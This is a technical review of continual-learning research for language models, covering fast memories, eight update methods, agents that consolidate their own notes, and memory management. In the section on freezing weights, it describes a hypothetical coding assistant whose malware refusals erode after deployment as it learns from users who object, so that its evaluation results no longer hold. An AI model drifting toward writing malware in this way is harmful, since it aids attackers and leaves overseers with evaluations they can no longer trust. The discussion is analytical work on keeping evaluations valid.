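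Both versions had 81,738 parameters. They had to recall which of 64 values belonged to a key, among 16 distractors with strongly overlapping keys. After 240 training steps, the version that wrote during the loop recalled the correct value in 52.0% of new examples, and the read-only version did so in 65.6%. The read-only version did better in 10 of 12 pairs of runs, where both runs in a pair started from identical weights and used the same data. The 95% interval for the difference was 4.3 to 22.8 percentage points. In a separate experiment with 960 steps, both versions reached 100%.

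The restriction therefore sped up learning on this task, and there is no evidence that it changed what the model could eventually learn. The longer experiment couldn't have detected a final difference, because the task had become too easy for both versions.

The main weakness is that the version that wrote during the loop made about seven times as many writes. Repeated writes act like a wider gate. If $\beta$ is 0.3, one write closes 30% of the gap between the old value and the new, and seven identical writes close about 92%. With overlapping keys, that alone would do more damage to other items. Jaber and Jaber say that separating the effect of timing from the effect of volume would require a third version, which makes the same writes after the loop with the same total strength, but they haven't run it.

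Another flaw in the comparison put the read-only version at a disadvantage. About 11% of its trainable weights had no effect and were there only to make the two versions the same size. The model also computes a score for how well its internal states fit together. A reviewer had expected writing during the loop to corrupt this score by changing the memory to match whatever state the model was in, but the score became better at distinguishing coherent states from corrupted ones as training went on.

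### A large fast memory and six domains

A memory with more slots should keep items further apart. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) turns the kind of memory layer used in sparse memory finetuning into a fast memory. Each layer has 262,144 slots, and the model reads only eight of them for each token. After every chunk of text, the model changes the slots it has just read so that they return the right values. If it read the same slot for several tokens, it averages their corrections.

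A learned gate controls both how strongly a token changes the memory and how much the model relies on what it reads there. When the model read an encyclopaedia article about a company it hadn't seen in training, the gate in a higher layer opened mainly for rare names. In models with full attention, the gates stayed close to zero because the model could already look back at the whole text. Zhao and Jones limited attention to the last 512 tokens during 90% of training, which led the model to write to and use its fast memory more.

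Rereading made a large difference, as it did in the two-item example. After a single pass through a text with five hidden numbers, some models answered correctly less than 10% of the time when researchers asked for one of the numbers. A second pass often raised accuracy above 50%, and further passes raised it above 70%.

To test longer-term learning, the researchers froze the ordinary weights and let the fast memory learn from six kinds of text in turn, including mathematics, court opinions and patents, using 4 million tokens of each. The model adapted quickly, and its error on each kind of text fell after it learned from that kind, but learning from later kinds often erased the gain.

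Each token changes few slots, but a long stream changes nearly all of them. Four million tokens with eight reads each make 32 million reads, or about 122 per slot in every layer. The method also encourages the model to spread its reads evenly, so few slots are likely to remain unchanged. Unlike Lin and colleagues' method, it has no rule that protects slots important to other text.

The models were small, with about 112 million parameters before the researchers added the memory. The paper shows the six-domain result only as curves and doesn't compare gates or decay rates in that experiment. The experiment therefore shows rapid overwriting, but not how much new learning a stricter gate would have prevented.

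### A learned writer for a permanent table

In *Delta N-gram*, Wu uses gates for a memory that lasts beyond one text. The pretrained n-gram table stays frozen. New information goes into a removable patch, $\Delta$, that the model adds to the table when it reads. A small writer network with 4.1 million parameters proposes a value $v_a$ and a gate $\beta_a$ for every row that each position in the text uses. If a block of text uses row $j$ a total of $n_j$ times, the update is

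$$\Delta_j \leftarrow \Delta_j + \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_a \beta_a\,(v_a - \Delta_j).$$

This is the delta rule with a separate key for every row, so writing to one row leaves every other row unchanged. Averaging the writes keeps the patch stable. If the method summed them instead, twenty writes with gates of 0.25 would multiply the old content by −4, and repeated updates could make the content grow without limit.

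The writer learned from ordinary text to store whatever would help the model predict what came next. On 64 news events, writing an earlier report into memory reduced the model's error in predicting a later report on the same event by 0.068 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The memory of an unrelated report gave a benefit only 0.024 smaller, so most of the benefit was not specific to the event. After 16 more articles, the total benefit was still 0.063, but the part specific to the event had fallen to 0.013.

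Wu then tested two writers on the seven inflection tasks from the earlier test of gradient updates. The plain writer processes new text without reading the patch, while the memory-aware writer reads the patch as it goes. The table gives the total correct answers out of 448 across the seven languages.

| Measure | Plain writer | Memory-aware writer | Gradient updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before writing each language | 138 | 138 | not reported |
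| Just after writing it | 126 | 131 | 283 |
| After all seven languages | 125 | 129 | 255 |
| Written examples recalled at the end | 103 | 112 | not reported |

Net acquisition was negative, as writing the examples lowered the number of correct answers by 12 with one learned writer and 7 with the other. Accuracy on the first six languages fell by 0.26 and 0.52 percentage points, far less than after gradient updates, but the model had learned nothing useful about the tasks from these writers. The examples weren't stored as isolated facts either, since the model could reproduce only 23% to 25% of them.

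The separate rows explain part of this failure. The model starts every answer just after the same formatting marks, so it reads the same 16 rows there whatever the question is, and thousands of answers competed for those rows. In a test on long conversations, the writer never wrote to those rows because the conversations contained no such marks. The model refused every question, whether its memory held the right conversation, the wrong one or nothing, and scored 0.44 out of 100. With the conversation in its context, the same model scored 56.79.

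Keys that separate items perfectly can therefore prevent interference but still make the stored information hard to use. The memory needs keys that differ between unrelated items but match when a question concerns something already stored.

An earlier prototype suggests that the writer's training also matters. Wu trained the writer on question answering with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and it retained all 16 facts after a second write, whereas gradient updates retained 2 to 4. But when the question was reworded, the model did no better than with an empty memory. It also forgot facts after more writes. In a sequence of sixteen writes, the model answered 46 of 64 questions correctly just after the relevant write, but only 19 at the end.

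The gradient updates show that the table can hold useful information about the inflection tasks, so the poor acquisition doesn't come from the table alone. Gradient training used the correct answers as targets, while the learned writer had been trained only on continuing text and never on such tasks. Wu considers this difference the most likely cause but hasn't tested it. The main results come from one model and one training run, and they don't separate the effect of the gates from that of the writer's training.

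## Frozen weights: eight ways of learning inside and outside the model

Wu's removable patch leaves the model's original table untouched. Most developers of commercial language models go further and fix every weight at release, though they may train a new version later. Anything a released model learns has to go into text, such as its instructions, its notes or the documents it can search. This puts its learning at the storage-based level described in the first section.

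Wilf-Townsend reported in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. The closest example he found was Tab, a coding model that the company Cursor updates several times a day.

### The safety case for freezing

Forgetting is one reason to freeze a model, and safety testing is another. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers usually train a model, freeze it, test it and then release it. Because the weights no longer change, the test results describe the model people use, at least until the next version. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 keynote talk, points out that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models also assume a single, unchanging base model.

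The Oxford essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, some users object to refusals and say they are security professionals, which is often true. If the assistant changes its weights towards whatever satisfies users, it gradually learns to comply when they object. Six months later the evaluators' report is wrong, even though nobody has attacked the assistant. The assistant could also forget its safety training, because later learning changes the same weights.

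Some laws also depend on models staying fixed. According to Wilf-Townsend, parts of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, which serves as a rough proxy for ability. The proxy becomes less reliable if models gain abilities in use. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proves that tests of a model's answers alone cannot guarantee how it will behave after an update.

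Freezing the weights doesn't freeze behaviour, though. A model's answer $y$ depends on its weights $\theta$, the question $x$ and any remembered text $m$ that comes with it:

$$y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x, m).$$

Before release, $m$ is either empty or artificial, but after months of use it may contain a long history of work. Even with frozen weights, the coding assistant could become just as lax if its notes said that people who object to refusals usually have a good reason.

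*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on agents that learn after release, raises this problem for evaluators. They could fill a memory with synthetic text of a realistic length, but the chains of cause and effect that build up over months would be hard to imitate. They could also regularly audit the agent with its current memory, but this would be expensive.

The essay still considers text safer than weight changes, provided people can read the text and it can't move the agent arbitrarily far from the version evaluators tested. The Oxford essay similarly distinguishes a harmful stored document, which someone can delete, from a harmful pattern in weights, which nobody knows how to remove reliably. But deletion only helps if someone finds the document, and by then the agent may have copied its contents into other notes.

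### Eight methods under one protocol

Developers therefore have reasons to freeze weights even if doing so reduces learning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* offers a way to examine that loss. It compares eight methods using Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, with its step-by-step reasoning mode turned off. In most of the experiments, the model went through a series of stages, and each method could update its own kind of store at every stage.

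- *GEPA* rewrites the instructions that come before every question, tries out each rewrite on sample questions and keeps the best.
- *ACE* maintains a written "playbook" of advice, and adds, keeps or drops individual items.
- *SFT*, or supervised fine-tuning, trains all the weights to reproduce correct answers.
- *SDFT*, or self-distillation fine-tuning, trains all the weights to match the word probabilities of a teacher, which in this study is the model from the end of the previous stage.
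- *GRPO* is a form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.
- *SDPO*, as this paper defines it, trains the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, with the previous stage's model generating both.
- *Cartridges* freezes the model and trains a small block of internal memory for each stage, which the model reads before the question.
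- *In-place TTT* changes some internal weights while the model reads an input and resets them before the next one.

The first two methods and Cartridges leave the original weights frozen. The SFT, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO versions in the staged tests can change every weight.

The paper's version of SDFT differs from the original in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), which shares two of its researchers with *RL's Razor*. There the teacher is the same model with a worked example in its prompt. The student answers without the example, and training brings its probabilities closer to the teacher's at each word of the student's own answer:

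$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t}),\; \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $c$ is the worked example, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and $D$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The method changes the weights so that the model can do without an example what it can already do with one. In the original experiments, one model learned three skills in turn this way and kept the earlier ones. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds little difference between self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning on a single task, so any comparison of the two probably depends on the order and number of tasks.

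The eight-method study takes its teacher from the previous stage, which is meant to keep the student close to its earlier self, and calls this version "stability-anchored". The teacher is presumably still given the worked example, since otherwise it would have nothing new to teach. *iSDFT* (2026) describes the original version as a "maximum-plasticity choice", because the student's target is the teacher itself and nothing stops the student from matching it fully. A result for one version may not apply to the other.

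The gap is wider for SDPO. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), SDPO stands for self-distillation policy optimization. According to *MulFeRL* (2026), the teacher in this method is the same model given written feedback on its answer. The eight-method study instead describes SDPO as "sequential DPO", which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The study's results are therefore weak evidence about the original SDPO.

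The training setups also differ in ways that affect the comparison. The four methods that train all the weights got 500 examples per stage and made only about 16 updates. In two of the settings, SFT used a tenth of SDFT's learning rate because the model collapsed at the higher rate. Cartridges and In-place TTT trained on material from all the stages so far, which amounts to replay, while the other methods saw only the current stage. In-place TTT also got 50 steps of slower training per stage, and the resulting weights did carry over to the next stage.

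### Three unrelated subjects

In the first setting, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances from the FinQA collection, and then to answer biology questions. GEPA raised the FinQA score by almost 40% during the finance stage, but after the biology stage the score had fallen almost to its starting level. ACE followed a similar pattern but was slightly more stable.

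SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting level on all three subjects. SDPO also ended above its starting level on finance and biology, and both methods kept tool use at around 55–60%. Cartridges and In-place TTT stayed mostly flat or got worse.

GEPA could evidently learn without changing any weights, so freezing them did not cause intransigence on FinQA. Freezing also did not prevent forgetting, because the new knowledge was in the prompt, which GEPA rewrote for biology. Because the weights had not changed, deleting the prompt would have restored the model's original abilities.

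Formatting may have caused part of this forgetting. Each subject required its own answer format, such as a boxed number for finance or a letter between tags for biology, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero. A prompt revised for biology may have lost the instruction to box numbers. An engineer could avoid this by saving a separate prompt for each subject, which takes almost no storage. The protocol carried forward a single prompt, which the optimiser could overwrite, so it tested a frozen model with one small, rewritable memory.

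The test sets were small, with 50 questions on tool use, 128 on finance and 68 on biology. A score of 55% on 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. SDFT kept much more of the finance score than GEPA did, but it is much less certain that SDFT's tool score stayed at or above the starting level.

### Catastrophic memorizing

A model that learned a mayor's name in 2024 should replace it when a new mayor is elected, without changing what it learned about other mayors. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* calls the failure to revise outdated facts *catastrophic memorizing*. Protection against forgetting can make this failure more likely. For example, if a teacher model gives the old mayor a probability of 0.6 and the new one 0.4, a student model that matches it perfectly will still give the old mayor the higher probability.

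The researchers compared four copies of Wikipedia, from 20 November 2025 to 1 February 2026. For each of the three intervals, they collected 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing. They also tested 50 unchanged facts. An answer counted as correct if its words overlapped enough with the expected answer, and the scores below are the share of correct answers.

GEPA scored highest on changed facts, with 0.18 in the first interval and 0.24 in the third, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT learned the changes poorly, and its accuracy on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the starting level on changed facts, including a 6.2-point gain in the second interval, and its score on unchanged facts did not move in the opposite direction. Cartridges averaged 0.8 points below the starting level on changed facts.

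SDFT's drop in score on unchanged facts probably comes more from the test than from the method. Many edits to Wikipedia only reformat a name or reorder a list. In one test question, the expected answer for a place twinned with São Paulo is "Buenos Aires", though a city can have many twins. The researchers repeated the experiment with edits that a language model had judged to be real updates, and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. SDFT's score on unchanged facts then stayed flat.

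The damage to other knowledge disappeared in the cleaner test, but SDFT and SFT still didn't learn the changed facts. SDPO and GRPO both reached about 0.22 in the last interval, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. These gains are small, and the test used only one random seed.

It isn't clear that any of the gains came from learning new facts. The paper lists the training facts and the test facts separately. If they don't overlap, training on the first could improve answers about the second only indirectly, for example by teaching the model to answer in the expected form. GEPA had a further advantage, because it chose its prompts by their scores on the validation set of changed facts.

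GRPO's results raise the same doubt. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so GRPO gives each correct answer a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight answers are wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question. A new mayor's name is therefore as hard to teach this way as the phone number in the section on LoRA.

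### Six years of financial filings

The third setting had a pattern to find, but the evidence for it was very weak. The model read a company's annual report, usually 10,000 to 13,000 tokens long, and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the following 30 days. It trained on about 500 reports per year from 2015 to 2020, in chronological order. The untrained model was right about half the time.

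SDFT's accuracy stayed at about 50% on the current and past years and rose to about 62% on future years by the end. Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58% on both. SFT remained near chance, and In-place TTT averaged 46.9%. GEPA and ACE got worse on future years, though ACE did better on past ones. GRPO got worse on both.

GRPO's reward was noisy because unrelated news also moves share prices. If a company's shares rose on such news after a gloomy report, GRPO would reinforce predicting "up" for gloomy reports. GEPA mostly added generic advice about financial analysis to its prompt. It didn't find anything as useful as the researchers' own simple rule of reading only certain sections of each report. They had found that this rule could make a profit on paper before the pandemic.

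The 62% figure is weak evidence that SDFT had learned something lasting. The data ended in 2020, so that was the only future year left at the last measurement. Its test set had just 50 reports, which again gives a standard error of about 7 points. A model that always gives the same answer can also beat 50% in a year when most shares move in one direction. Comparing SDFT with such a constant guess would help separate skill from luck.

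### Agents that act in a web application

The last setting used chains of web application tasks in which each step depended on the one before. In an email application, for instance, the agent might create a label, rename it, and then apply it to a message. A program checked the application's state after each step, and a chain counted as a success only if every step was correct.

The larger model, Qwen3-32B, kept its weights frozen and learned from an ACE playbook based on its earlier attempts. The smaller, Qwen3-8B, learned through LoRA fine-tuning on successful attempts by larger models. At every chain length, from one step to ten, both did better than the same models without the playbook or fine-tuning.

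The playbook helped most on three-step chains, where it raised the success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%. Qwen3-8B failed every chain longer than one step before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on only the successes of its teacher, Qwen3-32B, it completed 40.0% of three-step chains, 20.0% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. It also succeeded on 60.0% of single steps, more than Qwen3-32B did with or without the playbook.

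Models therefore learned with both frozen and trainable weights, but we can't tell from these results which allowed more learning, because the models differed in size and experience. ACE learned from about 25 to 30 chains, whereas fine-tuning used 551 successful attempts for single steps and more for longer chains. ACE also had no separate test set, so some of its gain may come from remembering particular tasks. A direct comparison would give two copies of one model the same attempts, let one write to a playbook and the other to its weights, and test both on new chains.

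*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* presents its results as evidence about which updates suit which kinds of change, and warns against reading them as a ranking. All the staged tests used one small model, and the researchers adapted the methods themselves. Larger models may make better use of written advice, since they are generally better at following it.

### A frozen model with a growing bank of cases

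GEPA lost its finance skills by rewriting a single prompt. The agent in *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead has a store that only grows. After each task, it saves the task, its plan and whether the plan worked. When a new task arrives, it looks up a few similar cases, including failures, and puts them in the prompt. The language models that make and carry out the plan stay frozen.

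The agent's behaviour is a mixture over the cases $c$ in its memory $M$:

$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{c \in M} \mu(c \mid s, M)\; p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c).$$

Here $s$ is the current task, $a$ is the plan, and $\mu$ is the probability of retrieving each case. Only $M$ and $\mu$ can change. Suppose the frozen model succeeds 80% of the time with one case in its prompt and 40% of the time with another. If the system retrieves the first case on 75% of attempts and the second on the rest, it succeeds 70% of the time. Better retrieval could raise this to 80%, but exceeding 80% would require a more useful case, because the model's ability to use a given case is fixed.

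In one version, $\mu$ picks the most similar cases. In the other, a small neural network learns to predict which cases will help, so this version trains some weights, though none in the language models.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect by switching the case memory off. The figures are average scores from a language model that rated how well each answer matched the correct one.

| Test | Without case memory | With case memory |
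|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 89.7 | 95.0 |
| Seven collections of questions for web research | 72.2 | 80.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 17.4 | 24.4 |

When Zhou and colleagues filled the memory with cases from four of the question collections and tested the agent on the other three, case memory raised its scores by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points, so the agent wasn't just looking up old answers. A few cases were enough to improve its scores on the web research questions, where average F1 rose from 59.9 with no cases to 63.6 with one and 64.5 with four, then fell slightly to 63.9 with 32.

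The evidence that the agent keeps improving as its memory grows is much weaker. Over five rounds on the web research questions, accuracy rose from 80.46% to 85.44% with learned retrieval, but it rose slightly more without any case memory, from 78.65% to 84.47%. The advantage from memory therefore shrank from 1.81 points to 0.97, and something other than stored cases must explain most of the improvement. Zhou and colleagues note that with about 3,000 training examples, the case bank soon contained little that was new.

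The paper also reports that *Memento* beat a system that learned by changing its weights, with an average F1 of 66.6 against 51.8. This doesn't show that a system learns better with frozen weights, because *Memento* used GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, while the trained system used a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. Even with its case memory switched off, *Memento* scored 59.9.

### What a model can infer from context and from its weights

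A fairer comparison gives one model the same information either in its context or through fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemini 1.5 Flash and a set of training documents in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They then asked questions whose answers followed from the documents but weren't stated in them directly.

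One test used invented celebrities from earlier work by Lukas Berglund and colleagues. The model might learn that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time* and then have to pick the film's director from four options. It was almost always right when the whole dataset was in context but almost always wrong after ordinary fine-tuning, even though guessing would have been right about 25% of the time.

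The fine-tuned model did worse than chance because it had learned which names follow descriptions. In training, it had seen some celebrities' names only before their descriptions, and others' in both orders. It therefore completed descriptions with names from the second group, even when the description belonged to someone in the first. Its weights had changed freely, but they stored the facts about the first group in a form that worked in only one direction.

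The difference was smaller in other tests. Lampinen and colleagues built a network of 110 categories of animals and objects from real relationships, but replaced the words with invented ones so that the model couldn't rely on earlier knowledge. With fine-tuning alone, the model then scored above chance on reversed facts, perhaps because it could also work out the answer from related facts. Context still worked better on reversals and on syllogisms, which combine two facts to reach a third. When the documents gave only the larger category something belonged to, and the model had to infer the rest, context had hardly any advantage.

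Lampinen and colleagues then combined the two approaches. They had a language model read the training documents in context and write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, which they added to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then did about as well as learning in context on the celebrity test, and better on several other tests. The weights could store the information in a usable form if the training text included its implications. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, facts also lasted longer in the weights when the training examples were more varied.

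Keeping the documents in context avoids that extra training, but the model has to read them again for every question. For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in context, because longer contexts caused interference. Their main results come from a single model and use invented words, which may make reasoning in context harder. In a preliminary test, performance in context fell when they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

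## Agents that rewrite their own notes

The agent in *Memento* keeps each past case unchanged. Many other agents use a language model to turn each finished task into a general lesson and work it into their existing notes, a process called *consolidation*. A short guide takes up less room than a collection of old attempts and may also help with problems the agent hasn't met. The model's weights stay frozen, so what the agent learns depends on how well the model edits its own notes.

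*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's notes often help at first and then get worse as the agent keeps rewriting them. In one experiment, the agent learned more when the researchers limited what it could do to its notes.

### From a solved puzzle to a lesson

Their main test bed, ARC-AGI Stream, generates visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the model has to write a program that makes the same change. The generator combines one of six rules for picking objects, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", with one of seven changes, such as recolouring or moving them. Puzzles with the same picking rule form a family. The researchers know the family and a correct program for every puzzle, so they can see when the model draws a lesson from puzzles from different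 families.

The agent has two stores. One holds *episodes*, which are past puzzles with their solutions, and the other holds lessons written in words. At each step the model can retain an episode, delete an entry, or consolidate some episodes into lessons. The experiments compare three regimes:

- Under *forced consolidation*, the model must write lessons at every step, and no episode survives to the next one.
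- Under *free choice*, the model decides what to keep and what to consolidate.
- Under *episodes only*, the model can keep or delete episodes but can't write lessons.

To consolidate, the model reads the current lessons and the chosen episodes, then returns a replacement list. It can keep an old lesson by citing its number, merge several lessons or write new ones. Any old lesson it doesn't cite disappears. In an example that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, the store held one lesson, about joining two grids side by side. After consolidating two puzzles about frames, the model returned two lessons about frames and left out the old one, although nothing in the new puzzles contradicted it.

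Lessons can also fade gradually. GPT-5-mini rewrote its notes 50 times while seeing only one puzzle, in which the largest object had to change colour. After the first round, the notes still gave "max size" as an example of what to measure. By the fiftieth, the instruction was only to find the maximum of some unspecified numeric attribute, which is too general for a solver to act on.

Given a free choice, the models filled their episode store quickly and wrote few lessons. Over 400 steps they generally solved more puzzles than under forced consolidation, and agents restricted to episodes did at least as well. When the solver could read only a free-choice agent's lessons, it did no better than without memory, but it kept nearly all of the improvement when it could read only the episodes.

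Zhang and colleagues say that free choice doubles the accuracy of forced consolidation, but their ten repeated runs with GPT-5.4 show no such gap. With one puzzle per update, free choice ended at 49.0% accuracy and forced consolidation at 43.2%. With eight, the figures were 39.8% and 47.8%, and with 32 they were 55.4% and 59.0%. The solver may have read only the lessons in these runs, which would remove the main advantage of free choice. The evidence for keeping episodes is therefore stronger than the evidence for letting the agent decide.

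### Forbidding edits to old lessons

Another experiment directly tested restrictions on writing to memory. GPT-5.4 received 400 puzzles with correct solutions, one at a time, and had to write lessons after each. The researchers then tested it on 50 new puzzles from the same families. All versions of the experiment used the same puzzles in the same order and differed only in what the model could see or change when it updated its lessons.

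| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy on new puzzles (%) |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6 |
| Rewrite the whole list | 43.2 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0 |
| Add or delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the solutions, described in words | 70.4 |
| Keep the solutions as program code | 76.6 |

Forbidding the model to edit old lessons raised accuracy by 6.8 points. Hiding those lessons as well while it wrote new ones brought the total gain to 26.8 points, probably because early mistakes could no longer influence later lessons. Every restriction improved performance on new puzzles, so intransigence was negative. The agent with unrestricted rewriting still did slightly better than one with no memory, but it lost most of what it could have learned from the solutions.

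Zhang and colleagues call in-place rewriting the most damaging single step, but the table gives little support for this. Hiding the old lessons and allowing deletion each added more than forbidding edits did. The scores for the restricted versions also appear to come from single tests on 50 puzzles, which have a standard error of about 7 points. A gain of 6.8 points could be chance, but a gain of 26.8 is much too large to be.

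With eight puzzles per update, forbidding edits raised accuracy from 47.8% to 56.0%, and allowing deletion as well raised it to 66.0%. Hiding the old lessons no longer helped. According to the researchers, seeing old lessons shows the model where new material belongs but also passes on old mistakes. The mistakes matter more over 400 updates than over 50.

Hiding the old lessons also becomes impractical over time, because the model can't check new lessons against them to avoid repetition. With eight puzzles per update, the store grew to 4.83 times as many entries as when the old lessons were visible, and eventually no longer fit in the model's context.

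The researchers attribute the remaining gap, from 70.0% to 76.6%, to information lost when the model first turns a solution into a lesson. But the 76.6% is for solutions kept as code. Solutions described in words scored 70.4%, almost the same as the hidden-lessons version, so the gap may reflect the difference between words and code.

An engineer can also restrict how often the model writes. Under forced consolidation, accuracy was 59.0% when the model updated its lessons after every 32 puzzles and 43.2% when it updated them after every puzzle. Seeing more puzzles at once gives the model a better chance of identifying which ones share a rule.

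### Failing at problems it had already solved

The paper's best-known result comes from 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The researchers streamed these puzzles through the consolidation loop, with the correct solutions available at every step, and the model's accuracy fell from 100% to about 54%. (The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the body and figures show it is the success rate.) When the model consolidated all 19 in one pass, it still solved 18.

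The fall from 100% probably overstates the damage. The researchers chose these puzzles because the model had solved them all, and a model that solves some puzzles only some of the time would likely miss a few on a second attempt even without memory. In ten repeats, the model averaged 55.8% with the streamed notes, close to the original figure, but only 70.0% with the notes written in one pass.

A larger test, which gives a better estimate, used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least once in ten attempts without memory. Its average accuracy without memory was 58.5% over ten runs. With notes from one pass through the stream, accuracy was 55.1%. After ten passes it was 38.5%, and the model never solved 13 of the puzzles. The model saw no new kind of puzzle between the first pass and the tenth, so the further loss of 16.6 points must come from rewriting the notes.

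Rewriting also hurt performance in other settings. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent that distils routines from past attempts scored 0.64 with notes based on 8 examples. With notes based on 128, it scored 0.20, the same as without memory. One of its routines led it to keep clicking "Next" instead of buying the product, and removing that routine raised the success rate.

Zhang and colleagues also gave OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, full control of the notes, so it could inspect, revise or delete anything in its memory. They ran it on four recent models. The table shows accuracy on 50 puzzles.

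| Model | No memory (%) | Peak (%) | After 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models declined from their peak, but the peak is the best of several noisy measurements, so some decline would be likely by chance. A wider comparison of seven memory systems has the same problem, because it also measures the drop from each system's best score. Comparing the last column with the first, which gives scores without memory, avoids this problem. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 10 points lower, GLM 5.2 ended level, and Claude Sonnet 5 ended 8 points higher. Ten points is only five puzzles. The results suggest that current models can't be relied on to maintain their own notes, but they don't show that notes always end up doing harm.

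Better instructions recovered some of the lost accuracy. When the researchers used GEPA, the prompt-rewriting method from the previous section, on an agent with degraded notes, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The winning prompt told the model to treat its notes as tentative hints and ignore them if they conflicted with the examples.

### How this differs from catastrophic forgetting

A network that learns new sums and loses the old ones also gets worse at problems it had solved. Zhang and colleagues give four reasons for treating faulty notes as a separate problem:

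1. The notes deteriorated even though the set of puzzles stayed the same.
2. Mixing different kinds of task in one batch made the notes worse, whereas mixing old and new examples usually reduces forgetting in a network.
3. The same experiences produced worse notes when they arrived one after another than when the model saw them all at once.
4. The notes became distorted. They contained procedures that had never been correct, and rules that had lost their exceptions.

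The third reason doesn't distinguish the two problems, because a network also does worse when it learns the same examples in sequence rather than together. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because puzzles from different families still arrived one at a time. Some of the damage also came from simply losing information, such as the lesson about joined grids.

The second and fourth reasons are more convincing. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, separate notes for each type of task worked better than one set of notes for all types. In ScienceWorld, which simulates simple experiments, the researchers compared notes built up over 15 tasks with notes written for one task at a time. Entries that a language model rated as overgeneralised accumulated about five times as fast in the combined notes.

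Because of this distinction, Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the episodes and consolidating them later and more selectively, rather than using replay or penalties on changing weights. Like replay, this preserves old evidence, but the agent reads the episodes when it needs them instead of training on them.

### Choosing which experiences to keep

In most of these experiments, the agent received correct solutions. In practice, an agent mostly has its own attempts to learn from, and many of those are wrong. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin et al., 2025) studies what happens when agents store their own attempts. Like the agent in *Memento*, these agents keep whole records of past tasks and look up similar ones.

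The experiments used three agents based on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one predicts the path a car should take, and one identifies attacks on a network. Each began with 100 or 180 records and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks under one of four rules. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| Rule for adding records | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
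|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Add only what matches the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Two of the three agents did worse when they added everything to memory than when they added nothing, and the third did about the same. Selective writing gave the best results, so here both free writing and a frozen memory reduced learning.

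The cause is what Xiong and colleagues call *experience following*. When a stored task closely resembles the new one, the agent tends to produce a similar answer, whether or not the stored answer was right. Suppose the health-records agent once counted hospital visits when it was asked to count patients. If it stores that attempt, it may make the same mistake on the next such question and store that too. As the memory grows, it contains closer matches, so the agent copies more and the quality of the records matters more. To check this, the researchers replaced the driving agent's stored answers with correct ones. Performance improved immediately, and under the add-everything rule the improvement grew as the agent completed more tasks.

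The strictest rule has an unfair advantage because it compares each attempt with the known answer, which agents in ordinary use don't have. This comparison stands in for a human reviewer. The rule in the third row, which relies on a language model's approval, is more realistic. It nearly doubled accuracy on health records, but the driving agent performed worse under it than with no additions. That agent's fixed memory contained only correct examples, so nearly any addition could lower the average quality.

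Deleting records can help as well. One rule scores each record by how well the agent did when it used that record. If the agent has retrieved a record $f$ times, with $f$ above some minimum, the rule deletes it when

$$\frac{1}{f}\sum_{m=1}^{f} \Phi_m \le \beta,$$

where $\Phi_m$ is the score on the $m$-th task that used the record and $\beta$ is a threshold. With the strict evaluator, this raised accuracy on health records from 38.9% to 42.7% and on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. Also deleting records that the agent rarely retrieved cut the health-records memory from 1,012 records to 248, with accuracy at 42.9%.

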